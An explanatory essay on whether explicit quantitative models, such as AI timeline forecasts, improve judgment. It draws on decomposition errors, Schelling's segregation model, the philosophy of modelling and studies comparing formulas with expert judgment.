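# Whether explicit quantitative models improve judgment about AI futures

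## What the dispute is about

An explicit quantitative model is a written set of inputs, numbers and rules for calculating a forecast or a value. Readers can check or change every part of it. People who study the future of artificial intelligence build such models to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and which research grants would do the most good. People usually answer such questions by overall judgment, which means weighing the considerations in their heads and reaching a conclusion without a stated rule for combining them. Forecasters, funders and critics disagree about whether the models improve on overall judgment, and about what to do when the two give different answers.

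### One question, two answers

Suppose a colleague asks a grant-maker how likely it is that AI will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. They use a definition from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold roughly at the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The grant-maker thinks for a moment and says 60 percent.

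The colleague asks how she got there, and she tries to work it out in steps. She gives 80 percent to AI doing all of a leading company's programming by then. If that happens, she gives 60 percent to AI also choosing experiments as well as the best researchers do. If both happen, she gives 70 percent to the systems being reliable enough for a company to let its researchers go. This is decomposition: splitting a hard question into parts, estimating each part and combining the estimates. A rule of probability joins the parts, with the upright bar standing for "given":

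$$P(A, B, C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B) = 0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \approx 0.34$$

The same person, with the same knowledge, now has two answers that cannot both be right. She could average her 60 percent and 34 percent to get 47, but that wouldn't explain why they differed. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested ways to reconcile the probabilities of an AI forecaster, which often clashed for related events. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Adjusting the numbers by arithmetic until they agreed improved the score by 2.8 percent. An untrained language model also made them agree, but worsened the score by 4 percent. The best result, a 9.3 percent improvement, came from a model they had trained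 to read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7 percent. The grant-maker likewise has to ask what reasoning led her to each of her two answers.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can produce too low an estimate for several known reasons. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that people underestimate how much success at the early stages should raise their estimates for the later ones, overlook other routes to the same result, and avoid very high probabilities, so that listing enough stages will make anything look unlikely. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages at 50 percent each. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance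 of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets stood at 74 percent.

The grant-maker may have made the first of these mistakes. Suppose she believes, when pressed, that AI progress will be either fast or slow, with even odds, and that her three numbers were averages over the two cases:

| | Programming | Choosing experiments | Reliability | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 95% | 90% | 85% | 73% |
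| Slow progress | 65% | 30% | 55% | 11% |
| Average | 80% | 60% | 70% | 42% |

Her beliefs imply 42 percent, not the 34 percent she had calculated. AI that had mastered programming would be a sign of fast progress, so she should have then put 66 percent on the choice of experiments, and then 79 percent on reliability. A Monte Carlo simulation does this sort of averaging on a larger scale. A computer runs the model thousands of times, each time drawing the inputs from ranges of possible values, and collects the outputs. The average is 34 percent if the computer draws the three inputs separately, and 42 percent only if it draws them together, as features of one world.

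A simulation also gives the spread of the results, here 73 and 11, neither close to the average. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6 percent for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to present the whole distribution because averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason in stages at all. Jeff Kaufman, whose staged estimate of the odds of reviving a frozen body Yudkowsky had ridiculed, disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He conceded that it is very hard to imagine having already been surprised several times, but pointed out that businesses routinely estimate in steps what share of visitors will end up buying, and that this works much better than guessing the overall share directly. His example favors staged estimates because a business can count how many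 visitors pass each step, whereas nobody has such counts for the grant-maker's steps.

Experiments on decomposition point to the same condition. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten quantities, some directly and some by multiplying estimates of their parts. Splitting helped with five of the six very large and unfamiliar numbers. For yearly car accidents in the United States, it cut the typical error from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. It hurt with three of the four smaller numbers. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, it raised the error from a factor of 4.9 to a factor of 47. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that the parts should be easier to estimate than the whole, and that their errors should not all run in the same direction. If two parts are each overestimated by 20 percent, their product is 44 percent too high, and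 with three parts it is 73 percent too high. The experiment used quantities from almanacs, not chances of a single event, but the warning also applies to AI forecasts, because a grant-maker who is too excited about AI in general will be too excited when estimating each part.

### Four things a model might improve

So far the question has been which number is closer to the truth. The most obvious way a model could improve judgment is by making it more accurate, and the Brier score measures accuracy, given enough outcomes.

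The grant-maker is also choosing between two grants. A three-year training programme is worth 10 units of useful research if people still do the research at the end of 2028 and nothing if they do not. A one-year project is worth 5 units either way. The usual way to compare them is by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. At her gut figure of 60 percent, the programme has a 40 percent chance of being useful, so it is worth 4 units and she should choose the project. At 34 percent the programme is worth 6.6 units and at 42 percent it is worth 5.8, so in both cases she should choose the programme. Her choice changes only at 50 percent, so correcting 34 to 42 improved her forecast, if her beliefs are sound, but did not change her decision. A more accurate forecast can even lead to a worse decision. If the best-informed figure were 52 percent, a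 forecast of 45 would lead her to the wrong grant, even though it is much closer than a forecast of 70, which would lead her to the right one.

Some decisions require an estimate of a policy's effect rather than the probability of an event. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field by the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that an official who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

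A model can also be worth building because it helps people find where they disagree. Suppose the colleague accepts the 80 and the 70 but gives AI only a 20 percent chance of choosing experiments well. The colleague's total is then 11 percent, and the two now know that they disagree only about that step and can look for evidence on it. Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus defends probabilities on these grounds in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), which imagines two people who put the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and at 10 percent. After an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the power grid, the sceptic moves to one in a thousand and the worrier to 10.2 percent, because the sceptic had given such an attack a 1 percent chance and the worrier 80 percent. The sceptic's figures are inconsistent, since a 1 percent chance of an attack times a one-in-a-thousand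 risk after it already makes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original total. Readers can catch this slip only because Hickman used numbers instead of a phrase like "very unlikely".

Writing down numbers may also help forecasters correct their views faster when new evidence arrives. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought forward its forecasts for AI that replaces human programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) listed the reasons for the changes in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. For example, Kokotajlo now thought that the length of coding task AI can complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that replacing programmers would take AI able to handle one-year tasks instead of three-year ones. Readers who doubt the new date can dispute these specific estimates.

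The same group's work shows how a model can forecast poorly and still help people examine their errors. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from an outside evaluator's report that AI was already speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then at under 4 percent. Because they had recorded that figure, they could say how far off the model had been and check its parts for the cause, though they reached no firm conclusion.

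### What to do with the output

One view is that the grant-maker should use the model's 42 percent, because her judgment has already gone into the inputs and overruling the result would let back in whatever bias the exercise was meant to remove. Kokotajlo came close to adopting a model's output in this way in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that he took the model's date for the automation of programming, moved it one month earlier and added a little confidence, partly because three ways of setting up the model had given nearly the same answer. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Kokotajlo supplied the inputs to all three, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views.

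Kokotajlo's two co-authors on the model both adjusted its forecasts using their own judgment. Brendan Halstead thought its 70 percent probability of automated programming by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60 percent. Eli Lifland moved the dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and cited a precedent. An earlier model had put a similar milestone in December 2028, Lifland had said 2030, and by August 2026 Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later, the whole group expected AI to take over all of AI research, including programming, during 2027, which would make the model's unadjusted date the better one. Companies also adjust statistical sales forecasts by hand, and Fildes and Goodwin found in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that they do so far too often.

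A more cautious approach is to use several models and cap the weight of each. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, named this cluster thinking in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). The grant-maker would compare the grants using her three-step product, her intuition and a survey of researchers, and she wouldn't let any shaky calculation decide the matter, however extreme its result. She might well reach a decision without settling on a probability.

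Others think the grant-maker should not put a number on such questions, at least where governments would act on it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view of the risk of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, by deducing it from a trusted theory, or by asking others to trust the forecaster's judgment. Extinction from AI has no similar past cases and no trusted theory, and forecasters' judgments of it vary widely. In a 2022 tournament on such risks, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while the median among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, was 0.38 percent. A state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons,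 and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a guess expressed as a percentage is one. They do not object to forecasting as research or as a help to private decision-makers such as the grant-maker.

Hickman replies that critics who call a risk negligible are also forecasting, using a model they have not written down. Sarma and colleagues agree partly with each side. They argue that officials should use forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, but should not tailor a policy to any single estimate.

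### Why AI makes this hard to settle

For AI, there are few results to check when choosing among these positions. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament reviewed it in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, all of them short-term. The AI Futures Project has graded part of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress on the measurable items at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later at about 75 percent. These grades cover only the start of one scenario, and its most important events come later.

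AI research will also become automated at most once. If that happens by the end of 2028, the grant-maker's 60 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 and her 34 percent forecast gets 0.44, where lower is better. If it doesn't, they score 0.36 and 0.12. Either way, one of the two methods will look good, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Even if 34 percent were exactly right, she would need about forty independent questions of the same kind for the better method to have a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead.

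For very rare events, it is practically impossible to judge forecasters by their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1 percent, and calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell them apart by the Brier score. They assume that the two answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far more than anyone will collect. A good record on ordinary questions is not a substitute. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about the long-term risks.

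Another difficulty is choosing what to compare a model with. A model whose date proves three years out falls short of perfect foresight, but it was still worth building if the grant-maker's own guess would have been four years out. People seldom record what they would have predicted without the model, so that comparison is usually missing. The tournament offers a rough substitute, since its participants mostly relied on judgment. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and subject experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two crude rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules, and both would fail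 if the pace of AI research suddenly jumped.

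## What models are for besides prediction

Because AI forecasts are hard to test against outcomes, people often defend a model of AI's future as a thinking tool. They use it to find assumptions, locate disagreements or see what matters, whether or not they believe its output. Some defend the timelines model behind *AI 2027* this way, as flawed but useful. The defence has a respectable history, and one of its best examples is a model that can be run with coins on a grid.

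### Schelling's board

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling moved pieces around a board to test whether a city's racial division shows that its residents want to live apart. In the small version below, each square is a house, X and O are two kinds of resident, and a resident's neighbours are the people on the surrounding squares (at most eight). Residents are content if more than a third of their neighbours are of their own kind, so they accept being outnumbered almost two to one. Discontented residents take turns, row by row from the top, moving to the nearest empty square where they would be content.

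```
 Everyone content     Two have left      After four moves

  .  O  X  O  .       .  O  X  O  .       .  O  .  O  O
  O  X  O  X  O       O  .  O  X  O       O  O  O  X  .
  X  O  X  O  X       X  O  X  .  X       .  O  X  X  X
  .  X  O  X  .       .  X  O  X  .       X  X  .  X  .
```

On the left-hand board, between 40 and 50 percent of each resident's neighbours are of the same kind, and nobody wants to move. Then one X and one O leave, and four of the remaining fourteen residents become discontented. The X in the top row now has only one X among its four neighbours. In each of the three closest empty squares, at most a third of its neighbours would be Xs, so it moves to the gap in the third row, where four of its seven neighbours are Xs. Its arrival cuts the share of Os around the O at the right end of the second row from a third to a quarter, and that O moves up into the corner.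 The X at the left end of the third row moves down into the corner. By now the O in the bottom row has four Xs among its five neighbours, and it moves to the gap among the Os in the second row.

Everyone is content again, but a single line would now separate all the Os from all the Xs. The share of all neighbours who are of the same kind has risen from 47 to 69 percent, though nobody wanted that. Each mover left fewer of his own kind in the place he left and added one to the place he went, and nobody took account of either effect.

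On Schelling's board of 13 by 16 squares, residents who wanted at least half their neighbours to be like themselves ended up with over 80 percent, or 90 percent when he moved them in a different order. When they wanted about a third, segregation was only slight, with fewer than 1.5 similar neighbours for each different one. The result depends on the exact rule. In that run, a resident with eight neighbours needed two of the same kind. *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive* (Sethi 2017) describes Schelling's 1978 version, in which residents wanted more than a third, so a resident with eight neighbours needed three. Schelling started with 60 people in a perfectly mixed pattern on a chessboard, removed 20 at random and put five back at random. However often he repeated this, the board ended up highly segregated.

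Schelling warned that these percentages apply only to an artificial checkerboard, so they are not forecasts for any real city. He had left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and acknowledged that his own mechanism might be the least important of the three. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Even if he is right, the model is a counterexample to the inference that residents of a divided city must want division. It gives no evidence that the residents of any real city are tolerant.

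### How a false model can help

Joshua Epstein, who builds simulations, argues that people who distrust models already use them, because anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold relies on assumptions. Nobody can check those assumptions until someone writes them down. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build an explicit model, including explaining, guiding data collection, putting plausible bounds on an outcome, finding the most important uncertainties and disciplining a policy debate. A model can explain events without predicting them. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes, but geologists cannot use it to say when the next one will strike.

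Epstein lists aims, though, and a modeller who claims one still has to show that the model achieves it, because a model's explanation or bounds can be wrong. Two older accounts explain in more detail how a model with false assumptions can lead to true conclusions.

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins argued that modellers of complex systems want generality, realism and precision but have to give up some of one to get the others. He preferred to give up precision, predicting that one quantity would be larger than another but not by how much. To check that a result did not depend on a convenient simplification, he built several models that simplified in different ways and kept the results they had in common. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. For example, three of his models all produced the result that species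 in an uncertain environment will evolve to live in a wider range of conditions.

Other results do not survive this treatment. In the standard equation for the growth of a population $x$,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{rx(K-x)}{K},$$

In the logistic equation for population growth, $r$ is the rate at which a species multiplies and $K$ is the number of animals the environment can support. Ecologists can derive from this equation that species which multiply faster have smaller populations on average, because they also crash faster when $K$ drops. Levins pointed out that subtracting a term $px$ for animals lost to predators, where $x$ is the population, can reverse the result. If $K$ is steady, the population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which is larger when $r$ is larger.

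Levins's models all shared one biological assumption, so their agreement could not show whether it was true. The same applies to the inputs shared by Kokotajlo's three versions of a timelines model.

The philosopher William Wimsatt argues in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* that a false model is useful if its users can tell which part of it is wrong. He takes an example from early genetics. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant was mapping genes on a fruit fly chromosome by how often pairs of them became separated in inheritance. His model was that genes lie in a line and that a break between two of them separates them. For genes A, B and C in that order, the rate for A and C should then equal the rate for A and B plus the rate for B and C. This held for genes close together, but for genes further apart the rate for A and C was too low, and the shortfall grew with distance.

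The pattern of the errors pointed to their cause. Two breaks between the same pair of genes put them back together, so an observer counts no separation at all. In 1919 J. B. S. Haldane worked out what rate $R$ to expect at map distance $D$ if breaks occur at random:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-2D}\right)$$

At distances of 0.2 and 0.3, the rates are 16.5 and 22.6 percent. Simple addition gives 39 percent for the whole stretch, and Haldane's formula gives 31.6 percent. The assumption that breaks occur at random was false too. Sturtevant had already found in 1913 that double breaks were rarer than chance would produce and that none occurred at short range, and he suspected that one break hinders another nearby. Both times, geneticists learned from how the data differed from a false model's predictions.

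This is harder for AI forecasters. Sturtevant had many pairs of genes to compare, while the AI Futures Project had to work out what was wrong with its model from only one surprise, the speed-up at Anthropic.

The historian of economics Mary Morgan and the philosopher Margaret Morrison, who edited the collection *Models as Mediators* (1999), describe models there as instruments that are partly independent of both theory and data. This independence lets people learn from models by building and manipulating them. With Schelling's board, for example, few people would guess the outcome from reading the rule, but they can discover it by moving a handful of coins.

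### What a good match cannot prove

A model that people have learned from may still be a poor guide to the world, and matching observations is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning establish that it is true. Natural systems are open, so influences that the modeller has omitted or cannot measure may always affect the result. Different models can also produce the same output. It is a fallacy to conclude that a model is correct because a correct model would match the data and this one does.

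Schelling's boards show the problem on a small scale. In one run, residents wanted half their neighbours to be like themselves. In another, they wanted three similar people on the eight squares around them and did not care who occupied the rest. In both runs, at least three quarters of neighbours ended up alike, and nearly 40 percent of residents had no neighbours of the other kind. An observer who saw only the final boards could not tell which rule had produced each one.

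AI development is at least as open a system as an aquifer, since wars, laws, chip shortages and stock market falls all affect it. A timelines model that gets one date right may have done so because its errors cancelled out. Oreskes and colleagues accept that a match between prediction and observation gives a model partial support but, like Epstein, they think models are mainly valuable as aids to inquiry.

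In *Escape from Model Land* (2022), the mathematician Erica Thompson uses "model land" to mean the world in which a model's assumptions are true, and warns that even careful modellers mistake results there for results about the real world. For example, a modeller might run a Monte Carlo simulation ten thousand times and find that 90 percent of the runs reach some milestone by 2032. This does not establish a 90 percent probability that the milestone will arrive by then, because none of the runs includes the possibility that the model is wrong. Thompson says modellers can leave model land by repeatedly testing the model against data they did not use to build it, or by making an explicit judgment about how the real world differs from the model. Most of the data needed to test models of AI over the next decade do not exist yet, so modellers have to rely on judgment.

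### Adequate for what?

If no model is true, people need another way to tell good models from bad ones. The philosopher Wendy Parker recommends asking whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. In *Model Evaluation* (2024), she notes that someone applying this test may have to consider more than how well the model matches its target. Climate scientists already work this way. In a 2022 talk, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, Parker described how they gave some climate models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other quantities.

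In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991), RAND analyst James Hodges gives a separate test for each legitimate use of a model that nobody can check against reality, such as a simulation of a future war. One such use is as a bound. In a combat simulation called JANUS, new weapons worked exactly as advertised and nothing went wrong by accident, so they did better than they would in a war. An analyst could therefore use JANUS to reject a weapon that failed in the simulation, but not to approve one that succeeded. Holden Karnofsky makes the same general kind of argument when he reads the biological anchors forecast, a 2020 estimate of AI timelines, as a bound. Such arguments work only if the user knows from other evidence in which direction the model errs.

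Judging a model by its purpose is harder when its makers and users are different people. Wallis (2026) raises this problem for data in microbiome research in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, and it applies just as well to AI forecasts. A group may publish a timelines model to provoke thought, and an official may then take a date from it for a briefing. Calling the model a thinking tool would describe the group's purpose accurately but not the official's.

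### When the defence fails

A simple test of how someone is using a model is to change the output, leave the reasoning alone, and see whether the decision changes. The grant-maker should fund the training programme at 42 percent and the one-year project at 60 percent. If she decides by the number, she is using the model as an oracle, so she has to defend the 42 percent as a forecast and cannot answer criticism of it by saying that the exercise was only meant to help her think.

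Hodges met a subtler version of this evasion at RAND. A programme manager argued that arms negotiators need a specific ratio of American to Soviet cuts. If nobody would accept a number without a model behind it, the manager saw no harm in using a model to produce one, as long as the analysts were satisfied with the number themselves. Hodges objected that this hides the number's real basis. He thought an analyst can get an idea from a bad model but needs other evidence to support it.

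Someone who really does use a model only for ideas faces a different problem, since almost anything can give people ideas. Hodges suggested, half in jest, that a research team could draw up briefing charts with blanks for the numbers and pay his 15-year-old nephew to fill them in. The team would throw away every set of numbers it could not explain and investigate the rest. Logically, it would be in the same position as a team with an expensive combat model, at much lower cost. Hodges concluded that such a model should be judged by how many good ideas it yields for the resources spent on it.

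Levins judged scientific models more strictly, by whether they generate good, testable hypotheses about important problems. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, contrasts statistical measures of fit with a decision-theory approach based on the value of information. Under that approach, a model is worth building if what people learn from it improves their decisions by more than the model costs.

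These ideas suggest a test for a model of AI's future. Before using the model, the grant-maker writes down her estimate, what she thinks it depends on most and which grant she favours. The model passes if she can afterwards name something she learned that would still hold if its output were wrong. For example, she learned from her three-step estimate that her three probabilities depended on one another, which she could confirm by examining her own beliefs, without waiting for 2028. Finding the exact step on which she and her colleague disagree would also count, as would finding evidence worth paying for. If she can name only the 42 percent, the model has failed, and if she is also more confident than before, it has done harm.

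She might have learned as much from an hour's conversation, so a test needs a comparison. A funder could give half its staff the model and the other half the same number of hours with a colleague and a list of considerations. Judges who did not know who had used the model could count the errors each group found in a set of arguments with known flaws, and rate the questions each group proposed to investigate. If the staff with the model did no better, the model would have failed as a thinking tool, even if the date it predicted proved correct.

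## Formulas against expert judgment since 1954

Few people record what they would have predicted about AI without a model, so nobody can say how much the models help. For simpler questions, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, researchers have been comparing formulas with experts for almost a century. They call a prediction mechanical when a fixed rule or formula combines the information, and clinical when an expert does so by judgment. The word "clinical" comes from psychology, but it also covers predictions by other experts, such as recruiters and bankers.

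### Meehl's contest

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each person, such as age, crime and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

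The psychologist Paul Meehl set rules for a fair contest in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) restates them: both sides must have the same information, and researchers must test the formula on cases they did not use to build it. The second rule matters because a formula with enough adjustable parts can match past cases, coincidences included, and then fail on new ones. Meehl found about 20 studies, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the experts. The experts seemed to win the other, but that result rested on a statistical error and should have counted as a tie.

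Many of the experts had more information than the formula. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's school record. The counsellors had this information plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women, but for men the equation explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

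A formula can also work when its inputs are opinions. In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Many of its 30 inputs were psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. Wittman chose the weights by judgment, guided by earlier studies. The scale was right for about 81 percent of the patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45 percent, even though the staff also judged the outcomes.

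### How often the formula wins

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest review, covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and clearly worse in 6 to 16 percent. Grove and Meehl describe one of these analyses, which counted a win only if the difference was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 percent accuracy. Formulas won in 64 studies, experts won in 8, and 64 were ties. The eight studies had no obvious common feature that would suggest a field where experts do better. Experience made little difference, and experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person. Mellers and colleagues report that a later review of mental-health practitioners also favoured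 formulas.

Grove and Meehl count a tie as a win for the formula because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But in AI forecasting, a gut estimate takes a minute and a detailed model takes far longer, so if the two are equally accurate, the model needs some other benefit to justify the extra time.

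The gap is sometimes wider in hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 review by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, combined 25 samples from 17 studies. It measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means the predictions are no use and 1 means they match the outcomes perfectly.

| Outcome predicted | Formula | Experts |
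|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Career advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

The experts did worse even though they knew the jobs and the organisations, and often had more information about the applicants. But the formulas were not very accurate either. With a correlation of .44, they explained about 19 percent of the variation in job performance, against 8 percent for the experts. Their advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for the accuracy a formula loses when it is applied to new people.

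The best evidence on the other side comes from medicine. *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) reports 46 comparisons between doctors and statistical rules for diagnosing conditions such as blood clots and broken ankles. The comparisons covered how many patients each method cleared and how many of those patients turned out to be ill. The rule never did better on both counts. In 36 comparisons it missed about as many illnesses as the doctors did, though in nine of these it cleared more patients and so would have spared them needless tests. In eight it missed more. Sanders and colleagues think that the doctors and the rules differed mostly in how cautious they were. If so, the better method depends on how much worse a missed clot is than a needless scan, which an accuracy score can't determine.

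In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors had recorded their findings in a structured way before judging. That may have given them some of the benefit of a formula, though these studies cannot show it. If it did, a grant-maker might gain something from listing her inputs even if she never multiplies them.

### Why formulas win

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes explained that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining that information. He cited a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Expert doctors had rated several features of each patient's biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the same doctors' ratings of the separate features did.

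Dawes also describes two applicants to graduate school. One has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants at the time had test scores between 500 and 800 and grades between 3.0 and 4.0, so an admissions officer can put both measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and add them:

| | Test score | Grades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 and 3.3 | 250/300 = 0.83 | 0.30 | 1.13 |
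| 680 and 3.7 | 180/300 = 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

With equal weights, the applicant with the better grades ranks higher, and that remains true unless the test gets more than 63 percent of the weight. The officer doesn't need to know the ideal weights, only that the test should get less than 63 percent. A committee that never sets weights may give more importance to test scores one day and to grades the next.

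Equal weights did well in practice too. Dawes compared three ways of predicting how teachers at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 psychology graduate students. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated only .19 with the teachers' ratings. A formula with weights fitted to past students reached .38 on new ones, and equal weights reached .48. The committee's figure is unreliable because it comes from 23 students, all of whom the committee had already selected. Equal weights could beat fitted ones because fitting picks up coincidences when there are too few cases. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases for each input. By that standard, a formula with five inputs for predicting when a profession will be automated would need data on 75 to 100 professions that had already been automated.

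Consistency helps so much that a formula can beat the expert it imitates. To build one, researchers record an expert's judgments of many cases, fit a formula to those judgments instead of to the outcomes, and then let the formula replace the expert. Dawes reports that such formulas beat 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at telling neurosis from psychosis. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, reviewed 35 studies and found that the formulas generally did better than the people, with no clear sign that the field or the person's expertise mattered. They use an equation that shows where the gain comes from:

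$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r_a$ is the expert's accuracy and $R_e$ is the accuracy of the best formula. $G$ measures how well the expert's usual weights match the best ones, $R_s$ how consistently she applies them, and $C$ how much she knows that the formula leaves out. A formula that imitates her has an accuracy of $G R_e$, because it applies her weights with perfect consistency. If $R_e$ is .5, $G$ is .9, $R_s$ is .75 and $C$ is zero, the expert's accuracy is .34 and the imitating formula's is .45. She would need a $C$ of about .20 to match the imitating formula, and Kuncel and colleagues report that $C$ is typically zero or very small.

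The result can still depend on how the formula is built. In a 1976 study, 43 loan officers tried to pick out which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, and formulas imitating them classified 72 percent correctly. Lewis Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had a few extreme values, and rebuilt the formulas. Of the new formulas, 72 percent beat the officers they imitated.

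### When to overrule the formula

Meehl gave an example in which anyone should overrule a formula. The formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Experts often cite cases like this to justify overruling a formula.

Grove and Meehl reply that experts cannot usually be right in most of the cases where they disagree with a formula, because they seldom outperform it overall. Suppose an expert and a formula make yes-or-no predictions about 100 people and disagree about 20. Exactly one of them is right in each of those 20 cases, so if the expert were right in 12, she would have four more correct predictions than the formula. The broken leg is different because nobody doubts that the professor is in a cast or that it will keep him at home. A parole board that has a feeling about a prisoner can't be sure that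 the feeling is accurate or what it implies about his future behavior.

Grove and Meehl also admitted that this argument has a gap, because it counts deliberate exceptions to the formula together with lapses in consistency. If the expert above made four deliberate exceptions and was right in three, but was right in only six of the other 16 cases, she would do worse than the formula overall even though her exceptions were good. She should follow the formula except in those four cases. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement, and they advised experts to set a high bar for exceptions.

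Later evidence from hiring suggests that managers override test results too readily. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to a low-skilled service job. Half of the completed jobs at these firms lasted 99 days or less, including weeks of paid training. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25 percent longer. But managers often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available, or a red one ahead of either, and the managers who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner.

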